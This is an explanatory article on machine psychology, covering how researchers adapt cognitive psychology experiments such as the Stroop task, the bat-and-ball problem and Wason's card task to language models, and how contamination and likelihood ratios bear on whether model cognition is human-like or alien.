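# Cognitive Psychology Experiments on Language Models: How to Run Them and What They Show About Alienness

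## Language models as subjects of psychology experiments

Machine psychology is the study of language models through experiments like those psychologists run on people. A researcher gives a model a task, changes one feature of the task and records how the answers change, often without looking inside the model. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) proposed the name and distinguished the field from benchmarking, the standard way of testing AI systems. Benchmarks are used mainly to compare models and improve their scores, whereas researchers in machine psychology try to find out what produces the answers, right or wrong.

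The subjects are large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They take in and produce text in a way that has no close human counterpart, which causes much of the difficulty of testing them fairly.

### How a model turns a prompt into an answer

A language model receives its prompt, the text given to it, as tokens rather than as letters or words. Software called a tokenizer produces these tokens by cutting the text into words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, which developers compile from text statistics before training. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the next steps for readers from psychology. In each of several dozen layers, the model computes an internal state, in effect a long list of numbers, for every token position. Through a mechanism called attention, the state at one position can draw on the states at earlier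 positions, but never on later ones. If a prompt contains a story and then a question, the question therefore cannot affect how the model processes the story. A person can reread the story with the question in mind, but from the question onward the model can only draw on the states it has already computed.

From the state at the last position, after the last layer, comes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This is next-token prediction. To produce a whole answer, the software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Researchers call the picking sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. If the model assigns token *i* a raw score *z_i*, its probability at temperature *T* is

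$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, the probabilities become about 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and about 67% and 33% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token.

The temperature setting limits what an experiment can measure. Hagendorff and colleagues advise using temperature 0 or a fixed random seed when a study needs exact reproducibility. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) took one answer per step at temperature 0, so it could not estimate how much a model's answers vary. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran every trial ten times per model and compared the averages with those of human participants. Ten runs of one model all sample the same system, however, so they may not vary as ten people's answers would.

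A language model uses information stored in its weights and information in its context, which is the current input. The weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network, and they change during training but not during ordinary use. Models can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, an ability known as in-context learning.

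Experimenters have to distinguish information in the prompt from information stored in the weights. A word list that stays in the prompt remains fully available to the model, so a "memory" test that uses one may involve no remembering in the human sense. A fresh prompt carries over nothing from the last one, whereas psychologists can't erase a human participant's memory between trials. The weights hold traces of the training text, which may include the published experiment and its answers, a problem researchers call contamination.

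### Base models, assistants and reasoning models

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token of an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The result is a base model, which continues text and may well follow a question with more questions. Developers then apply post-training to make it useful. The model learns to imitate example dialogues (supervised fine-tuning) and to favour the better of two candidate answers (preference optimisation). Many developers also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

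This later training produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before their final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computation when models are used.

The training stages of the Olmo 3 family are easy to follow because its developers publish their training data. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to build these models, reports that the developers pretrained a base model and fine-tuned it on examples of written-out reasoning. They then trained two models from it. An assistant, Olmo 3 Instruct, was trained on instruction examples, then with preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. A reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, was trained with preference optimisation on reasoning, then with more reinforcement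 learning. Both come in a smaller and a larger size. A claim that "Olmo 3" shows some human bias is therefore incomplete without the variant and size.

### The parts of an experiment

The Stroop task, a classic test of attention, is simple enough to show all the parts of a psychology experiment. A participant sees a colour word and has to name the colour of the ink, ignoring the word. The word and the ink colour match in one condition, as when RED appears in red, and conflict in the other, as when RED appears in blue. Nothing else differs between the conditions, so the conflict causes any difference in the responses.

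Hou and colleagues use data from 521 people for comparison. These people were 97.6% accurate without conflict and 92.5% accurate with it, a loss of 5.1 percentage points. The condition without conflict is the control. Because people do so well there, the experimenter knows that they can tell the colours apart, follow the instruction and press the right key, so difficulty with these tasks does not explain the loss.

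Accuracy doesn't show which wrong answers people give. On conflict trials, a participant can err by answering with the word itself or with some unrelated colour. People gave the word on 4.2% of these trials, which is more than half of all their errors. Another group could reach the same 92.5% accuracy by occasionally pressing a random key, but its error pattern would be different. The error pattern is better evidence than accuracy of what went on in the participants' heads.

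Because a text prompt has no ink, Hou and colleagues replaced the ink colour in the Stroop task with a written colour label. They also dropped the time limit, and with it reaction time, which is often the main measure in human studies. Their version keeps the contrast between the conditions, but a person doing the Stroop task has to hold back a fast reading habit while judging a colour by eye, whereas the model receives both the colour and the distracting word as text.

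Other tasks cross over with less damage. CogGym stores each experiment in a single specification and generates both a web page for people and a prompt for models from it. One of its sample trials concerns judgments of cause:

| Part of the trial | On the participant's screen | In the model's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The study's instructions | A fixed opening that assigns the model the role of participant, then the same instructions as plain text |
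| Stimulus | A picture and the sentence "A ball hits a switch, and the machine turns on." | The same sentence, and the picture as encoded data |
| Question | "How much did the ball cause the machine to turn on?" | The same question |
| Answer | A slider from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("Completely"), with the handle starting at 50 | The two ends of the scale in words, and a template for a number and a brief reason |

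Even here, the human and model tasks differ slightly. The handle at 50 gives the person a starting point that the prompt lacks. The model has to return its answer in a strict data format, which is an auxiliary demand unrelated to causes. The template also puts the number before the reason, so the stated reason cannot have helped produce the number.

### From single studies to batteries

Psychologists study behaviour partly because they cannot observe thoughts directly in the brain. Harvard Magazine's *Studying ChatGPT Like a Psychologist* reports a talk in which Tom Griffiths, a professor of psychology and computer science at Princeton, drew a parallel between people and language models, saying that both have opaque training data and complex internal mechanisms that are hard to access. Commercial models are opaque partly because developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary.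 Even many models with public weights are released without their training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the model family of that name, notes that the leading open work on reinforcement learning builds on models whose pretraining data has not been made public.

Access to a model's weights would not be enough to explain its behaviour. Hagendorff and colleagues argue that large models often behave in ways too complex to predict from what researchers currently understand of their weights. Developers train models for next-token prediction and then find abilities they did not design, so researchers have to test for them. Asking a model about itself is a poor substitute for testing, because answers to personality and morality questionnaires shift with the wording of the prompt. Hagendorff and colleagues treat these answers as facts about a model under one particular prompt, and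 put more trust in tasks where different inner workings would lead to different answers.

The first studies, in 2022 and 2023, typically tested one model or a handful, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, on one family of tasks. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz used decision problems, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues used logical arguments with believable and unbelievable content, and Tomer Ullman used stories about other people's beliefs. Wu and colleagues describe the literature that grew out of these studies as scattered, with each study using its own set-up, and its findings as strikingly mixed.

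Early results also became outdated quickly. *Do Large Language Models reason like us?* reports that, in one early comparison of human and model reasoning, the performance of ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed between tests a few months apart, not always for the better. OpenAI often modified its models without telling scientists. A result from that period therefore applies only to the version tested on that date, which may no longer exist.

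Researchers responded with batteries, which give many models the same set of tasks. CogBench (2024) gave seven tasks to 40 models. SimBench (2026) tests how well models simulate human behaviour. CogBattery, from July 2026, covers 13 experimental paradigms and 54 models with public weights. CogGym followed in September, with 50 models and 258 experiments from 100 published papers. Centaur, a related project, instead trained an existing language model further on records of human choices so that it would predict what people do.

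### What behaviour can show about an internal process

In such an experiment, the researcher expects behaviour Y if the system has some ability or representation X, and behaviour Z if it doesn't. Griffiths's talk gave an example using two ciphers, ROT13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and ROT12, which moves it 12 places. A system that really shifted letters should find the two about equally easy, while one whose answers depend on how common a kind of text is should do better on ROT13, because people on the internet use it to hide puzzle solutions and spoilers, and ROT12 is rare. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, decoded ROT13 but failed on ROT12.

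The gap is strong evidence against the first account. ROT13 also serves as a control, because success on it shows that the model could follow the request and write out a decoded text. The model might have decoded ROT13 by using a stored table of letter pairs or by recognising whole enciphered words, and this one comparison cannot distinguish between the two.

A model's failure on a test is hard to interpret because the model may have the ability being tested and still answer badly. People make mistakes in sums they know how to do, and linguists have long separated competence, the underlying ability, from performance on a given occasion. Laubrock found a similar gap in language models. He gave base models and their post-trained versions true and false statements, with and without negation, and trained probes, simple classifiers that try to recover a property from a model's internal states.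 The probes recovered the truth of the statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models still answered badly. Post-training repaired their answers. On another task, distinguishing human-written from AI-written German texts, post-training on average made the answers less sensitive to the difference. Someone who looked only at the answers would have concluded that the information was missing. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

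A model's success in an experiment is also hard to interpret, because the model may reach the same answers as people by different steps. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, explain this using the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the steps by which it solves it. For example, two pupils may both answer 56 to seven times eight, one by recalling the product and the other by adding up eights. A close overall match can even hide a failure on the one contrast the experiment was built to test. Hou and colleagues also conclude from their own data that a shared effect does not establish a shared mechanism.

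Reasoning models seem to offer a way around this, because they write down their steps. Some researchers use the length of the written reasoning as a stand-in for human response time. Shah and colleagues call this a linking hypothesis, an assumption about which model output corresponds to which human measure. They consider it promising but unproven. Written steps can misstate what drove an answer, and in some cases researchers could find the answer in a model's internal states before the model wrote its first step.

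Critics also warn that words like "reasoning" or "intuition" carry over assumptions from human minds to systems that work differently. Hagendorff and colleagues accept the warning but keep the words, arguing that mental terms do not map onto specific patterns of brain activity in people either, yet still help to explain what people do. That defence holds only as long as using a term helps researchers predict something new. Someone who says that a model "has" a human bias should be predicting how it will answer problems nobody has yet tried.

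Shah and colleagues therefore ask not only for a good fit but also for tests on several related effects and comparisons between models that differ in a known respect, such as size, training or a component that the researcher has disabled. If disabling a component removes the human-like pattern, the researcher has evidence about what causes it. Matching answers from a single intact model can't provide that evidence, however many there are.

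## Stating what would count as a human-like or an alien mind

A claim that a language model thinks like a person can mean that it scores as well as people do, makes the same mistakes, or reaches its answers by the same steps. Evidence for one of these may have no bearing on the others, so anyone who calls a model "human-like" needs to state the measure, such as accuracy or the pattern of errors. A mind is alien if it is organised so differently from a human mind that predictions of its behaviour based on human psychology fail. This definition doesn't imply that the mind is hostile or settle whether it is conscious.

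### Shared structure or alien prediction

Some people expect language models to share much of human cognition because humans wrote most of the text the models are trained on. That text reflects how people categorise things, what they expect to happen and how they argue. A model that predicts it well may have had to learn some of how human thinking is organised.

Supporters of this view cite studies in which researchers record people's brain activity while they hear or read language, then test how well a model's internal states predict the recordings. A commenter on *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a 2023 forum essay, listed about fifteen papers comparing brains and models. The commenter considered no single paper decisive but argued that together they show models representing meaning much as people do. The list also included a paper with a different explanation of why models fit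 brain data.

The essay defends the opposite view, that models are probably alien minds that happen to produce human text. Its central argument is that a system can predict a process well without working like that process. A programmer can often work out in her head what a short Python program will print. The computer gets the same output differently, by translating the program into machine code and executing the instructions. Likewise, a model could predict what people write by steps that no person uses. The essay accepts that the brain studies are evidence of some similarity, but only between models and the parts of the brain that process language.

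Another commenter defended the narrower claim that a model does the same sort of thing people do when they make snap judgments. On this view, GPT-4 played chess like a slightly drunk grandmaster in a very fast blindfold game, rather than like a novice trying hard. The commenter also proposed training a person and a new model on the same unfamiliar sequence to see whether both make the same errors in continuing it. The model could not have picked up those errors from human writing.

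### Imitation engines and played characters

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, compare language models with writing, print, libraries and internet search. They call these cultural technologies, meaning tools for passing on what other people know, and think it is a mistake to ask how intelligent the models are as agents. On their account, models are powerful imitation engines, but innovation takes a different kind of learning, in which the learner observes and acts on an unfamiliar part of the world to work out how it is arranged. Text can pass on an idea faithfully whether or not the idea is true, and a model trained only on text has no independent contact with the world to check the idea against.

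Their study of tools tests imitation and innovation separately. In one condition, participants chose which of several objects went best with a familiar tool. For the sleeve that protects a hand from a hot coffee cup, the expected answer was a coffee lid. In the other condition, participants had no sleeve and had to choose something else to hold the hot cup with. The lid was useless for this, and the right answer was a plant pot. Children aged three to seven chose correctly 88% of the time in the first condition and 85% in the second, while adults did so 85% and 96% of the time. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and an early Claude, did almost as well as people in the first condition but much worse in the second, where they again chose the lid.

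Yiu and colleagues gave no percentages for the models, so the size of the gap is unclear, and the result may not hold for models built since 2023. Their account still predicts that a model will do worse when the useful answer is not the one that text usually associates with the problem, and researchers can check this on any model.

The same group also used a "blicket detector", an invented machine that lights up only when the right blocks are on it. Four-year-olds worked out which blocks mattered by trying them. Models given descriptions in words of what the children observed struggled to do the same. The researchers meant the machine and the word "blicket" to be new to every participant, but some models cited the researchers' earlier papers as the source of their answers.

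Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a part. Its prompt typically sets out a character, such as a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as that character plausibly would. But the model does not settle on one character in advance, as an actor with a script does. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other has to guess it. A person chooses an object and sticks to it, whereas a model told to think of an object without naming it only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, without having chosen an object. If the guesser gives up and asks for the object, regenerating the model's reply will sometimes produce a different object that fits all the same answers. Similarly, several characters may fit the conversation so far, and the model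 could continue as any of them.

On this account, testing a model tells an experimenter about the character that the prompt called up. If so, a model should reason worse when it plays a careless student than when it plays a logician, and neither score would be the model's own. Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing base models, which lack the post-training that helps give assistants a friendly and helpful persona. They also noted that a model could commit to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue. Reasoning models can do something close to this.

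Both of these accounts are compatible with either human-like or alien cognition. People also imitate and play parts, and a model might do both through human-like steps or through quite different ones.

### A claimed proof that training cannot produce a human-like mind

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that nobody can feasibly build a human-like mind by training a system on human behaviour. They imagine an engineer who has perfect data and may use any learning method, present or future. The engineer collects examples of situations and human responses and looks for an algorithm that meets a low standard:

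$$P(\text{human-like response}) \ge \text{chance} + \text{margin}$$

A response counts as human-like if people might give it in the same situation. Chance is the share of all possible behaviours that are human-like. If people might do two of ten possible things, chance is 20%, and the algorithm only has to beat that by the margin, which is small. The engineer also does not have to succeed every time.

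Van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that even this modest task is intractable, meaning that the time and data it requires grow so fast with the complexity of the situations that no realistic amount is enough. Their proof starts from a problem already known to be intractable, which is to decide whether a small program could predict data from an unknown source perfectly or whether no program of that size could do noticeably better than chance. They argue that if there were a fast method for learning human behaviour, one could solve this problem quickly by running the method on the data and checking whether the resulting program beats chance. They conclude that no such method can exist and that current AI systems are at best "decoys", which look human-like only until someone tests them rigorously.

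*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof is flawed because it assumes a learning method that works on data from any source. The engineer only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Human chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. Because the proof uses no such facts about people, the same reasoning would show that nobody can train a program to distinguish bright images from dark ones, even though this is easy to do.

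This objection defeats the theorem as a claim about human minds. It does not show that training can produce a human-like mind, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does. The question is therefore still one for experiments. Van Rooij and colleagues' prediction that likeness will disappear under rigorous testing is worth checking, provided researchers agree beforehand on what counts as rigorous. Otherwise, a critic can dismiss any human-like result by saying that the test was too lax.

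### Infants, animals and models as "alien intelligences"

In *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, the developmental psychologist Michael Frank (2023) imagines a scientist who meets an alien intelligence for the first time and wants to know whether it has human concepts, understands other minds and reasons about cause and effect. Developmental psychologists have long asked the same questions about children, including infants too young to explain themselves. Frank suggests applying these psychologists' methods to language models.

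Melanie Mitchell extends the comparison to animals in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her keynote at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference. To show how easily intuition misleads, she uses pictures of a baby, a monkey and a robot that all seem to be smiling. The baby is probably happy, but in monkeys the expression signifies terror, and the robot is moving its face as programmed.

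Frank and Mitchell use "alien" to warn investigators against trusting their intuitions about a mind. Infants count as alien in this sense, even though they are human, because adults' intuitions about them are unreliable. Someone can therefore call a model an alien intelligence, and test it with appropriate care, without believing that it is organised differently from a human mind.

Minds can differ from an adult human's by different amounts and in different ways. An infant has a human brain and body but no language yet. A crow can't talk either, but it can find new uses for objects. A language model is fluent but has no body. A crow and a model might be equally far from a human adult on some overall score and still have very little in common. Being unlike people doesn't always mean doing worse. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* notes that models are sometimes far worse and sometimes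 far better than a person in a hurry at predicting the next token.

The essay also contains a thought experiment about where a model's character comes from. Suppose that an alien civilisation trained a model of the same design on its own internet. Would that model resemble the aliens or a model trained on human text? If it resembled the aliens, that would suggest that the training text mainly shapes such a mind, and models trained on human text should be fairly human-like. If it resembled the model trained on human text, the design and the training task would matter more. Both could also contribute, with a model's concepts coming from the text and some of its errors from the design. One participant in the discussion under the essay settled on "somewhat alien, not highly alien", which is plausible but can't be tested until someone specifies how to measure alienness.

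### Six levels of likeness

A claim of likeness can concern any of six levels:

| Level | The model matches people if |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | it is right about as often as they are |
| Direction of effect | a change in the task raises or lowers its scores when it raises or lowers theirs |
| Error pattern | it fails on the same items and gives the same wrong answers |
| Variability | its answers vary across runs about as much as people's answers vary |
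| Generalisation | the match continues on new items, and after changes that do not trouble people |
| Mechanism | it reaches its answers by the same steps |

Mitchell objects that almost all studies of AI benchmarks report accuracy alone. On the Stroop task, people averaged about 95%, but did about five points worse when the word and the ink colour conflicted. If a model were 95% accurate in both conditions, it would match people's overall accuracy, and you couldn't tell from that figure alone that conflict affects people but not the model.

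A second imaginary model might match the direction and even the size of the human effect, but give random colours rather than the word when it makes a mistake. A third might give the word as often as people do, but on the same trials in every run, whereas different people make this mistake on different trials. The formula of van Rooij and colleagues does not require human-like variability either. If people split evenly between two behaviours, an algorithm that always chose the same one would satisfy it.

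Mitchell and Martha Lewis found that GPT models failed to generalise when solving analogies between strings of letters. A typical problem states that abc changes to abd and asks for the analogous change to pqrs. An earlier study had reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem, including this one. Mitchell and Lewis then gave people and GPT models problems that used a made-up alphabet, with some letters reordered or with symbols instead of letters. People did about as well as with the normal alphabet, but the models did substantially worse.

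Mechanism is harder to observe, but a solver's explanation can give a clue to it. Mitchell's group tested OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of one grid of coloured cells turning into another, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The group also asked people and models to state the rule. When they produced the right grid, models stated the rule the puzzle's designers intended about 70% of the time, and people about 90%. Accuracy alone would not have shown this difference. The evidence is indirect, because neither people nor models necessarily state the rule they actually used. The difference is also one of degree, since people did not always state the intended rule either.

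A match in mechanism does not guarantee a match in accuracy, so the levels do not form a hierarchy with mechanism at the top. For example, two pupils can use the same method for long division while one makes far more mistakes.

### How much a result should change a judgment

A researcher with a result still has to decide how strongly it supports one account of the model over another. The likelihood ratio measures this:

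$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{human-like process})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{different process})}$$

The numerator is the probability of the result if the model uses a human-like process, and the denominator is its probability if the model uses some other process. A ratio well above 1 favours the human-like process, and a ratio well below 1 favours the other. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio, so a ratio near 1 barely changes them.

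Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a model solves logic problems by human-like reasoning or by retrieving answers to similar problems in its training data. The odds are then 1 to 1, or a 50% probability for each explanation. The table uses invented numbers to show how four results would change these odds.

| Result (all numbers invented) | Probability if human-like | Probability if retrieval | Likelihood ratio | New probability of a human-like process |
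|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a well-known test | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Passes a test with new problems that defeat retrieval | 0.85 | 0.20 | 4.25 | 81% |
| Makes an error that people often make | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 46% |
| Makes an error that people almost never make | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 6% |

The pass on the well-known test is weak evidence because a model that retrieves answers would probably pass too. The common error is also weak evidence that the model is alien, because a human-like reasoner would often make it. The second test is useful either way, since a pass raises the probability to 81% and a failure, with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.80 under the two hypotheses, would lower it to 16%. Errors such as failing to recall a learned fact in reverse, or to repeat certain strings, might belong in the last row.

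Adding more weak tests helps less than it may seem. Ten passes on well-known tests would raise the probability from 50% to about 64% if they were independent, but they are unlikely to be. If the training data contain one famous test, they probably contain the others, and having seen the tests in training could explain all ten passes.

In a real study, data from people help estimate how probable a result is under the human-like account. In the tool study by Yiu and colleagues, adults chose the useful substitute 96% of the time, so a model that reasoned as adults do should rarely choose the coffee lid. But such a model might still fail because of an awkward answer format or some other auxiliary demand. This possibility makes failure more probable under the human-like account, so failure is weaker evidence of a different process.

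How strongly a pass supports human-like reasoning depends on which other process the researcher has in mind. A model that guessed at random would almost never pass a long, well-known test, but a model that retrieved memorized answers could, so a pass is strong evidence against guessing and only weak evidence against retrieval. Two people can therefore disagree about what the same pass shows because they are comparing human-like reasoning with different alternatives.

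A model could also make the same error as people without being human-like. If a problem has many possible wrong answers and the model gives the one people usually give, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the model may have retrieved the answer from training text that records people making that mistake. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* adds that some tasks have no clear right answer. One of its examples is a Python session in which the user sets a variable to 3 and the computer then reports its value as 4. A person and a model predicting the next line would both have to guess what went wrong, and they could make the same guess for different reasons.

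The essay expressed doubt that comparing errors without examining the mechanisms behind them would be convincing, but conceded that such experiments could be informative. If they could not, every behavioural result would be equally likely from a human-like or an alien mind (a likelihood ratio of 1), so behaviour could not be evidence for either.

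## Choosing reasoning and bias tasks the model has not memorised

A reasoning problem can show how a model reasons only if the model has not already learned the answer. Many of psychology's best-known problems do not meet this condition, because textbooks and websites have published them for decades, usually with the correct answer, the common mistake and an explanation of why people make it.

One such problem comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Contamination could lead a model to either answer, since it may be repeating the published solution or the published mistake.

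Removing every copy of the problem from the training data would not stop a model from piecing together an answer from similar questions and answers there, without having the general ability that the problem is supposed to test. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell calls this "approximate retrieval", a term borrowed from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati.

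### Four remedies

An experimenter can start by changing the objects and numbers in the problem. Suppose a notebook and a pen cost $2.60 together, and the notebook costs $2.00 more than the pen. The pen costs 30 cents, but the tempting wrong answer is 60 cents. This change prevents word-for-word recall, but a model that has learned the method "subtract the difference, then halve" from similar problems will still answer correctly.

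Changing the problem's structure makes the recipe fail. Suppose the bat costs $1.10 and the ball costs $1.00 less than the bat. Now the ball does cost 10 cents, and a model that says 5 cents is probably answering the famous problem instead of the one in the prompt.

An experimenter can also invent the rules, for example by putting the alphabet in a new order and asking which letter follows f. The model then has to use the order in the prompt, because its training text gives a different one. This adds the auxiliary demand of keeping track of an unfamiliar order, so the experimenter should check separately that the model can do so.

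Finally, the experimenter can ask the model which published study a task comes from. In the blicket-detector study by Yiu and colleagues, some models named the source without being asked. A correct reply shows that text about the experiment was in the training data, though the model may still have worked out its answer to the task. A wrong reply is little evidence that the task is new to the model, because a model can learn an answer without learning where it was published. The question is therefore most useful for finding items to discard, and it should go in a separate prompt so that it can't cue the model to recall the study during the task.

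Altering a problem can make it harder for everyone, so human participants need to attempt the new version too. A fall in the model's score points to memorisation only if the human scores stay about the same. Researchers have applied the same logic to stories about false beliefs.

### GPT-3 as a participant

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave GPT-3 both famous problems and newly generated tasks. They began with twelve vignettes, each a short description of a situation followed by a question. GPT-3 answered six correctly, and Binz and Schulz classed all twelve answers as human-like.

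The classification was generous because it accepted any answer that was either correct or a common human mistake. In Wason's selection task, for example, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and participants choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but most people choose A and 4. GPT-3 chose A and 7. It also avoided a common error in a problem about taxi colours, but made the usual mistake on all three items of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Its pattern of errors was therefore a much weaker match with people's than twelve out of twelve.

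Small changes to the vignettes led GPT-3 astray:

| Problem | Change | GPT-3's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Card selection | The same cards in the order 4, 7, A, K | Turn over A and K |
| Taxi colours | 15% of taxis are blue and 85% green, but the question is about a black one | 20% |
| Bat and ball | The bat costs $1.00 more "than the bat" | 10 cents |

The reordered cards are the strongest evidence. Reordering them did not change the logic of the problem, so GPT-3's earlier success must have depended partly on the familiar wording or order. The altered bat-and-ball problem is weaker evidence, because a person reading quickly might also miss the second "bat".

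Binz and Schulz then generated task prompts with a program, so that GPT-3 could not have seen the exact text. In one task, GPT-3 chose between the two gambles in each of more than 13,000 pairs. They scored its choices by regret, the expected payout of the better gamble minus that of the chosen one. The largest GPT-3 model beat chance but did worse than people, and the three smaller models did no better than chance.

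To look for biases, they compared GPT-3's choices in pairs of problems that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had designed. In a test of framing, for example, the two problems are equivalent, but one describes the outcomes as gains and the other as losses. If GPT-3 chooses a given option with probability *p₁* in one version and *p₂* in the other, the size of the effect is

$$\text{log-odds ratio} = \ln\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_2/(1-p_2)}$$

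Probabilities of 70% and 40% would give about 1.25, and equal probabilities would give 0. Binz and Schulz arranged the comparisons so that a positive value meant a bias in the human direction. GPT-3 showed three of the six biases they tested. It was sensitive to framing, preferred certain outcomes to risky ones, and gave too much weight to differences between small probabilities. It did not show the reflection effect, in which people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. Kahneman and Tversky's problems are famous too, so this part of the study is less protected against contamination than the rest.

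In the bandit task, named after slot machines, a player chooses repeatedly between two options with unknown average payouts. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, and the player then makes either one or six free choices. With six left, trying the less familiar option is worthwhile because the player can use what they learn in later choices. People try it more often when they have more choices left, but GPT-3 did not. GPT-3 still did better than people overall, with lower average regret (2.72 against 3.24).

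Another task tests whether a player plans or acts from habit. The player picks a spaceship to planet X or planet Y but arrives at the chosen planet only 70% of the time. An alien on the planet may hand over treasure. Suppose the ship to X lands on Y instead, and the player finds treasure there. A player acting from habit will repeat the rewarded choice and take the ship to X again, while one who plans will switch to the ship that usually reaches Y. GPT-3 tended to switch, as a planner would. People show a mixture of both.

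GPT-3 did worst on causal reasoning. The task described substances in wine casks and asked how often substance C would be present, given that someone had either found substance B or added it. If A causes both B and C, finding B makes it more likely that A and C are present, but adding B does not. If B causes A and A causes C, finding B and adding it have the same implications for C. GPT-3 correctly distinguished finding from adding in the first structure, which on its own would have looked like causal reasoning. But it made the same predictions for the second structure, which served as a control, so Binz and Schulz concluded that its correct answers were probably accidental.

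Generated prompts rule out verbatim recall but not approximate retrieval, because the training text may describe these tasks and how people behave in them. The results also depended somewhat on the task's cover story. When Binz and Schulz changed the bandit task from a casino to an investment fund, GPT-3 began to favour the option that had appeared more often.

### Intuitive errors and believable conclusions

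Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski tested a series of OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on problems like the bat and ball. They also used semantic illusions, which are questions with a false premise that people tend to overlook, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark (the ark was Noah's). *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a review by Tang and Kejriwal (2024), reports that models before ChatGPT gave intuitive answers, while the ChatGPT models answered rigorously. The ChatGPT models often wrote out their working, but they remained accurate when the experimenters prevented them from doing so.

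The review also covers a study by Palminteri and colleagues that used variants of the Cognitive Reflection Test and the "Linda problem". The Linda problem describes a politically active woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Many people choose the second, although it can't be more probable than the first. Of the seven models or model families tested, only GPT-4 avoided such errors.

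Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Compare these two arguments:

- All birds lay eggs. Robins lay eggs. Therefore, robins are birds.
- All birds lay eggs. Crocodiles lay eggs. Therefore, crocodiles are birds.

The two syllogisms have the same form and are both invalid, but people accept the first more readily because its conclusion is true. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested five models for this effect, including GPT-3.5 and several from Google, using syllogisms like these, simpler inferences and the Wason task. People find the Wason task much easier when the rule is a familiar social one, such as "anyone drinking beer must be over 18". The models showed these content effects too, reasoning better when a problem's content supported the logical answer.

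The effect runs in the same direction as in people, but it is weak evidence of a human-like process. A believable conclusion is usually also more probable text, so a system trained to predict text might favour it without evaluating the argument.

Some apparent biases persist when the surface content of a problem changes. In an experiment described by Tang and Kejriwal, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 decision biases, using both standard problems and new versions about running a business. The models behaved consistently across the two sets, so their answers were not just memorised responses to the standard wording. In another experiment, GPT-3.5 made more rational budget decisions than people, but its performance dropped significantly when prices were presented in a less standard form.

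Other studies found errors that people seldom make. Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi of University College London, writing in *Royal Society Open Science* in 2024, gave seven models problems from classic research on human biases. The models often answered irrationally, but frequently not in the way people do, and they gave inconsistent answers when asked the same question again. Counting only wrong answers would have made this look like a human-like weakness.

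Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) examined the direction of effects on a much larger scale by repeating 156 published experiments from psychology and management with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Depending on the model, the models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects (the effects of changing a single feature) and 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. The models' effects also tended to be larger than people's, and the models showed a significant effect in 68% to 83% of the cases where the original experiment had found none. Simple recall of the published findings would have reproduced these null results too, so recall can't fully explain the models' results. But a model that finds an effect in almost every experiment will match many human effects even if it is poor at predicting which ones are real.

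### An analogy in an invented alphabet

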